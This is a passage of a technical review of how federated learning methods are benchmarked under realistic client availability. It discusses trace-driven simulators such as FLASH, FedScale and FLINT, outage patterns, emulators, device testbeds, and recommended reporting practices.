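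The oracle kept Oort from choosing absent clients, but the server did not replace clients that left during training, which happened in 6–8% of selections. Ordinary asynchronous Oort reached the target 5–7% sooner than the oracle version when it received FeLiX's status reports and could replace such clients. Its median round fell from 258.9 seconds to 4.9. Google's server already chooses only among phones that have checked in, so the comparison with uninformed Oort overstates what FeLiX would add to Google's system.

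REFL discarded every update more than five rounds old, which wasted about a quarter of its uploads. With a longer limit, it might have come closer to FeLiX. FeLiX also needs extra traffic for its evaluations, which used 20 of its 163 gigabytes on CIFAR-10 and 583 gigabytes with the larger speech model.

Conditions can also be too harsh to show which method is better. In experiments by Garg and colleagues, when every client was available, the round-based version of Oort learned more slowly than the asynchronous version but reached higher accuracy. On the recorded trace, both versions stalled at chance level, so they would have looked equally good on that test alone.

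### Synthetic and recorded outages

*Discount Yourself* (Wang, Xiao and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) compared methods under many kinds of client absence in decentralised federated learning, which has no server. In each round, every available client averages its model with those of its neighbours in a network, then trains the result on its own data. A client that returns after an outage has no up-to-date global model to download. On recorded phone traces, the returning client's own model was the most outdated of those it averaged in 85–93% of returns.

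Existing rules give less weight to neighbours' outdated models but not to the client's own. The new rules, called SFG, apply the same discount to both. In the basic version, a model's weight halves for every round it is behind the freshest one, so a model ten rounds behind gets about a thousandth of the freshest model's weight. A second version, SFG-L, also counts outdated material that a model has absorbed through averaging. Otherwise, a client that averages with an outdated neighbour and then trains for one round would look completely fresh. A third, SFG-Cut, ignores any model that is more than a round or two behind by SFG-L's measure.

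The experiments covered three image datasets and eight patterns of outage, five synthetic and three recorded. Each combination had five runs, and within each run every rule had the same data, network, outages and order of training examples. The gains below are in percentage points of accuracy over plain averaging, for two recorded patterns and the synthetic pattern most like them.

| Outages | Time unavailable | Average outage | SFG | SFG-L |
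|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, in bursts | 80% | 10 rounds | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| FLASH trace, strict conditions | 82% | 7.6 hours (46 rounds) | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| STUNner, a separate phone trace | 82% | 8.6 hours (52 rounds) | 2.1 | 4.5 |

The synthetic outages produced the correct ranking of methods but overstated SFG-L's gain by half and roughly doubled SFG's. They matched how often phones were unavailable but made each absence much shorter. The agreement between FLASH and STUNner also matters because many other studies rely on FLASH's recording alone.

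Other synthetic patterns did change the ranking. When clients had different outage rates averaging 60%, SFG-L gained 1.2 points, less than DFL-AA (1.7 points) and limited merging (1.9 points). DFL-AA gives less weight to neighbours' old models and corrects for unreliable links, while limited merging, a 2023 rule, ignores models with too little training behind them. When each client was absent at random and independently in each round, rules with a sharp cutoff beat SFG-L by up to 2.9 points. Under the other patterns, those rules were within 0.2 points of SFG-L on average.

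Independent random absence is the easiest kind to program, but it was among the least representative in this study. A returning client's own model was the most outdated in only 37% of returns, because most outages lasted a single round. Wang and colleagues traced part of the unusual gain to averaging fewer models, which helped even without outages, but they could not explain all of it.

All three SFG rules beat plain averaging in each of the 24 combinations of dataset and outage pattern, but the order of the leading rules was much less stable. Across all the tests, SFG-Cut gained 3.97 points and limited merging gained 3.84, a difference too small to rank one above the other.

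One experiment shows why researchers should not judge realism by the baseline's score. At a fixed level of unavailability, changing which clients failed together altered the accuracy of the baseline, plain averaging, by at most 0.78 points. But when neighbours failed and returned together, the gain from the new method, SFG, fell from 3.8 points to 0.7, because returning clients had no neighbours with fresher models.

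The main weakness of the tests on recorded traces is that Wang and colleagues assigned phone traces at random to positions in an artificial network. Real neighbours may share a router, a power supply or a daily routine, so SFG could gain less in practice than these tests suggest.

Methods that work with a server can also fail without one. In these tests, an adaptation of MIFA, which reuses absent clients' last updates, lowered accuracy by 15.6 points. Giving the old models less weight turned that loss into a gain of 2.87 points.

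### Choosing the test that suits the method

A reasonable objection is that researchers with this much choice will pick the traces on which their own method wins, whereas an idealised benchmark is at least the same for everyone. If a useless method has a 5% chance of appearing to win under any one outage pattern, it has a 34% chance of appearing to win at least once in eight independent tests. Selection can also change the size of a reported advantage. From the FeLiX results, someone could honestly quote a speed advantage by a factor of 1.26, 1.76 or more than 4, depending on which result they chose.

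But idealised benchmarks also favour some methods, namely those that need every client to be present, and they too leave researchers free to choose the dataset, cohort size and settings. It would be better if people other than the method's inventors fixed a set of scenarios beforehand and every paper reported results for all of them. The set could include ideal clients as a control, independent and shared outages with the same average availability, and recorded traces from at least two sources. It would also specify what information the server has, so that nobody accidentally compares a method that uses this information with one that doesn't.

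Poor results are harder to leave out when the test scenarios are set in advance. SFG-L's poor result at 60% unavailability is public because Wang and colleagues reported all eight patterns, though they chose the patterns themselves.

A method can also look fragile under realistic conditions because researchers tuned it for ideal ones. For example, Yang and colleagues list one learning rate for SignSGD, and a different rate might have shortened its 20.5 hours on FEMNIST. To rule this out, each method needs the same number of trial runs in each scenario, with separate runs for the final comparison. When Wang and colleagues chose a new learning rate for each rule, SFG-L still gained 4.1 points, compared with 1.7 for the strongest rule that gives less weight only to neighbours' old models. Poor tuning of that rule's learning rate therefore does not explain the gap.

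The same team admits that they ran the pilot supporting SFG-Cut's cutoff after seeing test results for the two candidate values, although the choice changed average accuracy by at most 0.16 points. They also registered in advance one test of whether settings measured separately for each outage pattern would beat fixed ones. The measured settings did no better.

Tuning all methods equally can still make one that needs a lot of tuning look better than it would in deployment, because an operator cannot run dozens of trials on customers' phones. Reporting each method's result with its default settings as well would show how much it depends on tuning. If everyone tunes on the same published trace, researchers will gradually fit their methods to the habits of those particular phone users. Benchmark organisers could limit this by keeping some traces private until researchers have submitted their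 final methods.

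## How the realism of a benchmark is established

Agreeing on standard scenarios would make comparisons between methods fairer, but the simulated phones could still behave differently from real ones. Even a simulator that replays recordings of real phones combines those recordings with speeds measured elsewhere and rules its designers chose, and any of these can be wrong.

### One client in a trace-driven simulator

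A trace-driven simulator actually trains the model, usually on GPUs, and simulates only the timing and client absences. It needs an availability trace, a computing speed and a connection speed for each client. It also needs a virtual clock and a rule for handling clients that become unavailable during training.

FLASH's recordings contain a new entry whenever a phone's screen, lock, network or battery changes state. Suppose one phone has these entries on one evening:

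| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 21:00 | The owner plugs the phone in at home, on Wi-Fi, and keeps using it |
| 21:20 | The owner locks the phone |
| 21:30 | The owner picks it up again |
| 21:45 | The owner unplugs it |

FLASH counts a phone as available while it is idle, charging and on Wi-Fi, so this phone is available from 21:20 to 21:30.

A round starts at 21:25 and the server selects the phone. Lai and colleagues calculate a client's time in FedScale from the amount of data it transfers and the number of examples it processes. If the model and the update are the same size, this comes to

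$$\frac{S}{b}+m\,\ell+\frac{S}{b},$$

where $S$ is the size of the model, $b$ the connection speed, $m$ the number of examples and $\ell$ the time per example. With a 20-megabyte model, a connection of one megabyte per second and 640 examples at half a second each, the phone needs 20 + 320 + 20 seconds, or six minutes. It would finish at 21:31, but its owner picks it up at 21:30, so the simulator discards the update.

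A graphics processor may need only seconds for the same training, so the simulator keeps a virtual clock and calculates when each selected client would finish. If the server needs 100 updates, the simulator moves the clock to the moment the hundredth one arrives, then checks every trace at that time to see who is available for the next round. The order in which the processors handle the clients makes no difference.

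Because the clock determines which part of each trace the simulator reads, wrong speeds also make the wrong clients available. Suppose training starts at 22:00 and real rounds take eight minutes, but simulated rounds take four because the simulated phones are too fast. After 100 rounds, the simulator has reached 04:40 the next morning, when many phones are charging, while the real system would have reached 11:20.

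FLASH and FedScale stop a client's work when its slot ends. *FLHetBench* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) instead adds the time a phone spends unavailable to the time it needs for the round. If the owner in the example plugs the phone in and locks it again at 23:00, the phone could do its last minute of work and report at 23:01. The same interruption then produces a straggler instead of a dropout, and the server would still receive the update if it waited long enough. The rule in FLASH and FedScale is closer to Google's system, in which phones abort training when they no longer meet the conditions for taking part.

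### Where the data come from

FLASH, FedScale and LinkedIn's simulator, FLINT, all work in roughly this way but use different data:

| | FLASH | FedScale | FLINT (advertising model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | One week of phone use by 136,000 users of a keyboard app | The same recordings | Two weeks of sessions in LinkedIn's app |
| Conditions for training | Idle, charging and on Wi-Fi | Charging | App open, on Wi-Fi, battery above 80% |
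| Computing speed | Three phone models | AI Benchmark, a public test of many phone models | 27 device models |
| Connection speed | 30 volunteers' phones | MobiPerf, with over 100,000 phones | Puffer, a study of video streaming |

The availability data are FLASH's main strength. Yang and colleagues collected 180 million entries, starting on 31 January 2020. They acknowledge that the data come mainly from Southeast Asia and Latin America and may not represent people elsewhere. But they argue that keyboards are a major use of federated learning, that the dataset is large enough to cover general patterns, and that other researchers can plug in their own traces.

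The recording also covers only one week, which is shorter than some training runs. Google trained its Japanese keyboard model for 38 days, so simulating that run would mean replaying the week more than five times. Someone who was travelling that week and never charged their phone while on Wi-Fi would be missing from the whole simulation, although in reality they might have joined in the second week. Replaying a short recording therefore exaggerates how many people never take part.

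FLASH has much less data on device speed. Its recordings contain more than 1,000 types of phone, too many to test. Yang and colleagues matched these to 296 models in AI Benchmark, assigning the few it did not cover at random, and then matched those models to three phones they had measured (the Samsung Note 10, Redmi Note 8 and Nexus 6). Every FLASH client therefore computes at one of three speeds. If clients hold similar amounts of data, a slightly shorter deadline can exclude every phone in the slowest group at once, whereas a real population would lose phones gradually as the deadline shortened.

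Volunteers ran an app that measured their connection speed every two hours. Yang and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to each volunteer's results and randomly assigned one of these distributions to each simulated client. If 1% of people have a very poor connection, a random group of 30 has a 74% chance of including none of them. FedScale covers far more phones, but Zhang and colleagues criticise it for storing a single value for each device, which leaves out changes in the network over time.

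Both simulators also lose the connection between a phone's speed and its owner's habits. FedScale takes speeds and availability from different groups of people. FLASH's recordings list each phone's model, but Yang and colleagues describe assigning traces and speeds to clients at random. People with slow phones may also have less access to Wi-Fi, as Hard and colleagues' suspicion about check-ins would suggest. If so, a simulator that assigns speed and availability separately may understate how many people never contribute, because it spreads the two obstacles over different people.

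### One recording, several eligibility rules

Lai and colleagues count a phone as available whenever it is charging and write that this follows real deployments. Google, however, also requires the phone to be idle and on an unmetered network. Under the charging-only rule, the phone in the example would be available for 45 minutes instead of ten. It would finish at 21:31, and its update would count if it were among the first 100 to arrive. Lai and colleagues limit their speed data to phones on Wi-Fi with more than 2 gigabytes of memory, but this does not restrict when a simulated phone can train.

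The rule matters because slots are often short. Lai and colleagues found that many last only about as long as a training round, which takes a few minutes. A stricter rule reduces the number of phones available at any moment. It also breaks long slots into shorter ones, so a phone is more likely to drop out after the server has selected it.

Wang and colleagues at LinkedIn compared their own traces with the FLASH recordings. They report that the number of available phones varied fourfold in the recordings and 14-fold at LinkedIn, where the conditions were stricter and users' locations also affected the pattern. (Another of their figures, a low of 15% of the weekly peak, would make LinkedIn's variation about sevenfold.) They suggest adjusting the recordings to suit each deployment. That is sensible, but it means that readers can't tell how often a paper's clients were available from the dataset's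 name alone.

### Agreement with production figures

Researchers can test a simulator's realism by comparing it with a company's logs, checking whether client behaviour is correctly related to the data, comparing its timing with that of real devices, and checking whether it correctly predicts which method will work better in deployment. On the first test, FLASH roughly matches what Google reported. Its phones follow a similar daily cycle, and 11.6% of selected clients failed, compared with Google's 6–10%.

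This agreement is reassuring but weak evidence of realism, because a tighter deadline would have raised FLASH's failure rate. Matching an average failure rate also does not show that the clients that fail in the simulation are the ones that would fail in a real deployment.

The range of client speeds is also hard to match. *Robust Federated Learning Under Real-World Client Churn* describes its range of about 1 to 60 seconds as matching Meta's production figures. That is roughly a sixtyfold difference, but the times of Meta's clients varied more than a hundredfold, so the benchmark would be missing the fastest clients, the slowest, or both.

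Google's 2026 figures allow a better test. In the Japanese training run, only 24% of available phones ever contributed. A simulator could copy the run at one five-hundredth of its size, with 71,000 phones, 13 places per round and 3,000 rounds. If participation matched Google's, about 17,000 phones would contribute, compared with about 30,000 under uniform random selection. The simulator would also have to copy Google's limits on repeat contributions, and a mismatch could reflect differences between Japanese users and those in the recordings. But the test would take little computation, because it only involves counting the phones that take part, without training a model.

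Zhang and colleagues already simulate participation without training a model. They use it to score how difficult a population is for a server with a deadline. Let $S_i$ be the number of times client $i$ takes part successfully, $S^*$ the number expected if all clients were identical and always available, and $N$ the number of clients. The score is

$$\frac{\log\!\left(1+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min(S_i,S^*)\right)}{\log\!\left(1+N S^*\right)}.$$

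A score of 1 means every client takes part at least as often as expected. The cap, $\min(S_i,S^*)$, prevents very active clients from making up for absent ones.

Even so, the score can miss participation bias. Suppose each of 100 clients should take part ten times. If all of them take part five times, the score is 0.90. If half take part ten times and the other half never do, the score is also 0.90, although the model has learned nothing from 50 of the clients. To show that a simulated population matches a real one, researchers need to compare the whole distribution of participation.

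### Links between behaviour and data

FLASH assigns traces to clients at random so that the traces work with any dataset. Yang and colleagues also tried giving M-Type users their own traces, which made little difference.

The check covers the case closest to FLASH's own data, but it compares accuracy for the population as a whole, which can hide losses in small groups. If 5% of users wrote in an unusual dialect, were rarely available, and saw accuracy fall from 8% to 4%, overall accuracy would drop by only 0.2 percentage points, which would be easy to overlook on a graph.

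The task was also forgiving, because a model can learn common words from other people's data. FLASH's check might have turned out differently with data that only a few people have, such as the digits held only by slow clients in Hard and colleagues' simulations.

Other researchers cannot easily repeat the check because Yang and colleagues withheld M-Type for privacy reasons. FedScale cannot be used for it either, because its OpenImage photographs come from people who uploaded them to Flickr and its availability traces come from people who used a keyboard app, so there is no true pairing to restore.

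Researchers without matched data can test how much the pairing of traces and clients could matter. They can assign the traces with the lowest availability to the clients with the rarest data, train again, and compare the result with that of random assignment. If the results are similar, the pairing probably does not matter for that task. If they differ, the random result is only one of several plausible outcomes. The experiments that made availability depend on image classes show how large the effect can be, but not how strongly availability and data are linked in real life.

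### Agreement with real devices

Neither FLASH nor FedScale has been fully compared with real phones. Yang and colleagues measured training times on three phones but left validation against a real deployment for later. Lai and colleagues measured the time and energy that two phones needed to train on one batch. Their software can run on real devices as well as in simulation, but they did not run the same federated training both ways and compare the results. FedScale's results agree with those of other simulators when its traces are turned off, but this shows only that the training code works as expected.

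*FedFog* (2025) compared its simulator, which models training on small devices near the edge of a network, with 16 Raspberry Pis. Training times on the boards were within 8% of the simulated ones, and energy use was within 5.4%. The paper concludes that researchers can confidently use the simulator for large systems with limited resources. That conclusion goes too far because the boards all had the same processor speed and memory, so the test shows little about a varied population of phones that people unplug and carry away.

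LinkedIn avoided one source of error by measuring its own models. Wang and colleagues put each model into a test app, sent it to 27 kinds of phone and tablet in a commercial test centre, and trained it there on 5,000 examples:

| Model | Trainable parameters | Average training time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny neural network | 1,510 | 5.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Network with sparse features | 189,000 | 61.8 s | 44.2 s |
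| Network with a medium embedding | 208,000 | 3.3 s | 2.2 s |
| Image-style network with a large embedding | 390,000 | 70.1 s | 50.8 s |
| Multi-task network | 922,000 | 238.4 s | 178.1 s |

The model with 208,000 parameters trained 19 times as fast as the one with 189,000, so a simulator that estimated training time from model size would have been badly wrong about their relative speeds.

FLINT estimates how long each client takes by drawing a speed at random from these measurements and a connection from Puffer. If it draws new values for every task, as the description suggests, a phone that is slow in one round may be fast in the next. That gives realistic times for individual tasks but removes the persistent differences between clients that cause a server to exclude the same people repeatedly. The simulated population can therefore be wrong even if the measurements of each phone are accurate.

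### Emulating memory and networks

Some clients have too little memory to train a model, however long the server waits. According to *PracMHBench* (2025), training VGG16, an image-recognition network, takes more than 8 gigabytes of memory even with eight images per batch. A simulator that treats weak devices only as slower would show them finishing late, when in reality the training would crash.

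*Emulating Heterogeneous Client Execution in Federated Learning*, first released in February 2026, describes an emulator that limits memory as well as speed. The emulator restricts the graphics card, the main memory, and the processor's speed and number of cores, then runs the actual training in a separate process. The training fails if it needs more memory than the emulated machine has.

A device emulator can be checked against real hardware. For example, a real graphics card with 2 gigabytes of memory and its emulated version were both unable to train ViT-Base, an image-recognition model. The emulator also ranked 17 device configurations much as AI Benchmark did, with correlations of at least 0.91.

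Emulation can rank devices correctly and still get the size of the differences between them wrong. In one test with ViT-Base, the slower of the two real cards that could run it took 3.3 times as long per batch as the faster one, but its emulated version took only 2.0 times as long. A simulated server would therefore spend too little time waiting for the slower card. Emulated timings generally matched real ones better with small batches than with large ones.

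The emulator also represents desktop computers rather than phones. Its mix of hardware comes from a survey of users of the gaming service Steam, which could suit a study of language models on home computers but not one of phone keyboards. The emulator does not model storage speed or processor caches in detail, and it has no equivalent of FLASH's traces of when people use their devices.

*FLEET* takes a similar approach to networks. It runs each client in its own software container and lets researchers set the speed, delay and data loss of each link. In a test with ten clients on a copy of a European research network, irregular bursts of background traffic delayed the slowest client more than traffic that rose and fell smoothly, and the delays varied more.

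FLEET compares emulated runs with and without traffic, but does not compare them with runs on a real network. It also does not yet model Wi-Fi or mobile connections, so its realism for phones is untested. It is better suited to organisations connected by fixed lines.

The most direct alternative is real hardware. Božič, Faustino and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the Testbed for my Federated Learning Research?*, describe CoLExT, a shared laboratory with 28 single-board computers and 20 Android phones. It can measure energy use, which they say simulations based on traces cannot do reliably. In one test, FedProx with all clients taking part gave the highest accuracy but used almost 350 kilojoules. FedAvg with 40% of clients per round was four percentage points less accurate but used about 100 kilojoules. An operator concerned about battery life might prefer FedAvg, but a benchmark that reported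 only accuracy would not show the difference in energy use.

Such a laboratory is expensive. Božič and colleagues put the cost at up to about $1,000 for a high-end phone, $500 for a single-board computer and $1,000 for a precise power meter, not counting the work of maintaining the equipment. A laboratory also doesn't reproduce how people use their phones, such as taking them to work or unplugging them to make a call, so researchers still need traces to decide when each device is available.

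### Predicting which method will win

A simulator could get many details wrong and still be useful if it reliably picked the better of two methods. To test this, researchers would publish the simulator's prediction, then run both methods on real phones to see which did better. One correct prediction would be weak evidence, because a random guess would be right half the time. Five correct predictions in a row would happen by chance only about 3% of the time if the comparisons were independent.

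None of the work on FLASH, FedScale or FLINT includes such a test. Yang and colleagues and Lai and colleagues compared methods only in simulation. Wang and colleagues projected that LinkedIn's advertising model would train in 4.2 days and perform 1.85% worse than a centrally trained one, but they did so to help decide whether to deploy federated learning at all. Comparing these projections with a later live run would be valuable, although it would test predictions about one system rather than a ranking of methods.

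A team at Meta could also test a simulator against the company's live runs with and without over-selection. The team would give the simulator the same model, population and server rules, then check whether it reproduced both the faster training and the harm to clients with the most data. Outsiders would find this difficult because the users' data are private. The team could also easily adjust the simulator until it matched the known results, so matching a new comparison would be stronger evidence.

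FedScale grew out of its developers' need to evaluate Oort, their own client-selection method, according to *FedScale Accepted to Appear at ICML’2022*, a post on the site of FedScale co-author Mosharaf Chowdhury. Existing benchmarks were too small and too uniform to show the problems Oort was meant to solve. Research tools normally begin this way, and it doesn't mean that FedScale favours Oort, but good results for Oort in FedScale are weaker evidence than they would be in a benchmark built by someone else.

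### The case for idealised benchmarks

Since no simulator has passed all four tests, one could argue for keeping the clients ideal. An idealised benchmark makes it easier to identify causes. When Charles and colleagues found that larger cohorts brought diminishing returns, they could rule out dropouts as the cause because there were none. Researchers also needed idealised runs for comparison when they measured the harm from realistic clients.

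Idealised benchmarks also take less computing to repeat. Testing a method under eight outage patterns with five runs each takes 40 runs, compared with five for a single set of ideal clients. The experiments reported by Yang and colleagues used more than 5,700 GPU hours. A research group with a small budget may learn more from five careful runs than from one run in each of five complicated scenarios. Božič and colleagues, who built a laboratory of real devices, still consider simulation essential for developing new methods quickly.

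Invented differences in client speed can also make a benchmark less accurate than giving every client the same speed. The 2026 emulation study compared ways for organisations to exchange models. In a star, they all communicate through a central server, while in a ring, each passes its model to the next. On one network, the ring was 8.1 times as fast as the star when all clients had the same speed and about 8.5 times as fast with emulated hardware. It was 11.2 times as fast when speeds were drawn from a Pareto distribution, which produces a few extremely slow clients. If the emulated figure is the most accurate of the three, the equal-speed benchmark came closer to it than the supposedly more realistic Pareto one.

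But the same study shows why an idealised result supports only a narrow claim. On another network, a tree-like arrangement was faster than the ring when speeds were equal, at 101 milliseconds per cycle against 109. With emulated hardware, the ring was faster on both tasks, at 106 milliseconds against 110 and 109 against 113. The differences are small, but a researcher who tested only equal speeds would have recommended the wrong arrangement.

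Researchers can isolate a cause without ideal clients by keeping the same realistic traces, data and random choices in two runs and changing only the method. They can also vary device speed and availability separately, as Abdelmoniem et al. and Yang et al. did. Combined runs are still necessary because some effects appear only when slow devices and limited availability occur together. For example, a slow phone with a lot of data may lose its contribution only because training is still running when its owner wakes up.

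An idealised benchmark can support a claim such as "this method needs fewer rounds when every client takes part". It is also useful for finding errors in code, checking a theory and rejecting methods that fail even in easy conditions. Showing that a method trains faster on phones requires realistic timing and client absences, which an idealised benchmark lacks. Showing that it is fair to people with old phones also requires a realistic connection between people's phones and their data.

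### What a paper should report about its clients

The phrase "real-world traces" leaves most of these choices open. For readers to judge how far a result applies, a paper should report:

- Where and when the availability data were collected, the exact conditions for training, and what the simulation does when the recording ends. The lowest, average and highest share of clients available are more informative than the name of the dataset.
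- How the researchers paired traces, speeds and data. They may have assigned them at random, taken them from the same person, or built in a connection deliberately.
- How many kinds of device the speeds cover, whether a slow client stays slow from round to round, and whether holding more data makes training longer. Readers also need to know whether the simulation includes fixed overhead, changing connections and memory limits.
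- The server's cohort size, over-selection, deadline and minimum number of updates, how it treats late or interrupted clients, and what it knows about availability in advance.
- How many selected clients failed and why, how many clients never contributed, and how accurate the model is on those clients' data. The paper should give training time in both rounds and hours.
- The model's size and the resources it uses on a real device, as Wang and colleagues recommend. LinkedIn limits important models in its own app to 10 megabytes, and one of its text models began with a word table of more than 500.
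- Results for ideal clients with the same data, cohort size and amount of tuning, so that readers can see how much the simulated behaviour changed.
- Which comparisons with production logs, matched user data, real devices or live trials support the simulator, and whether they covered the same kind of client and task as the new experiment.
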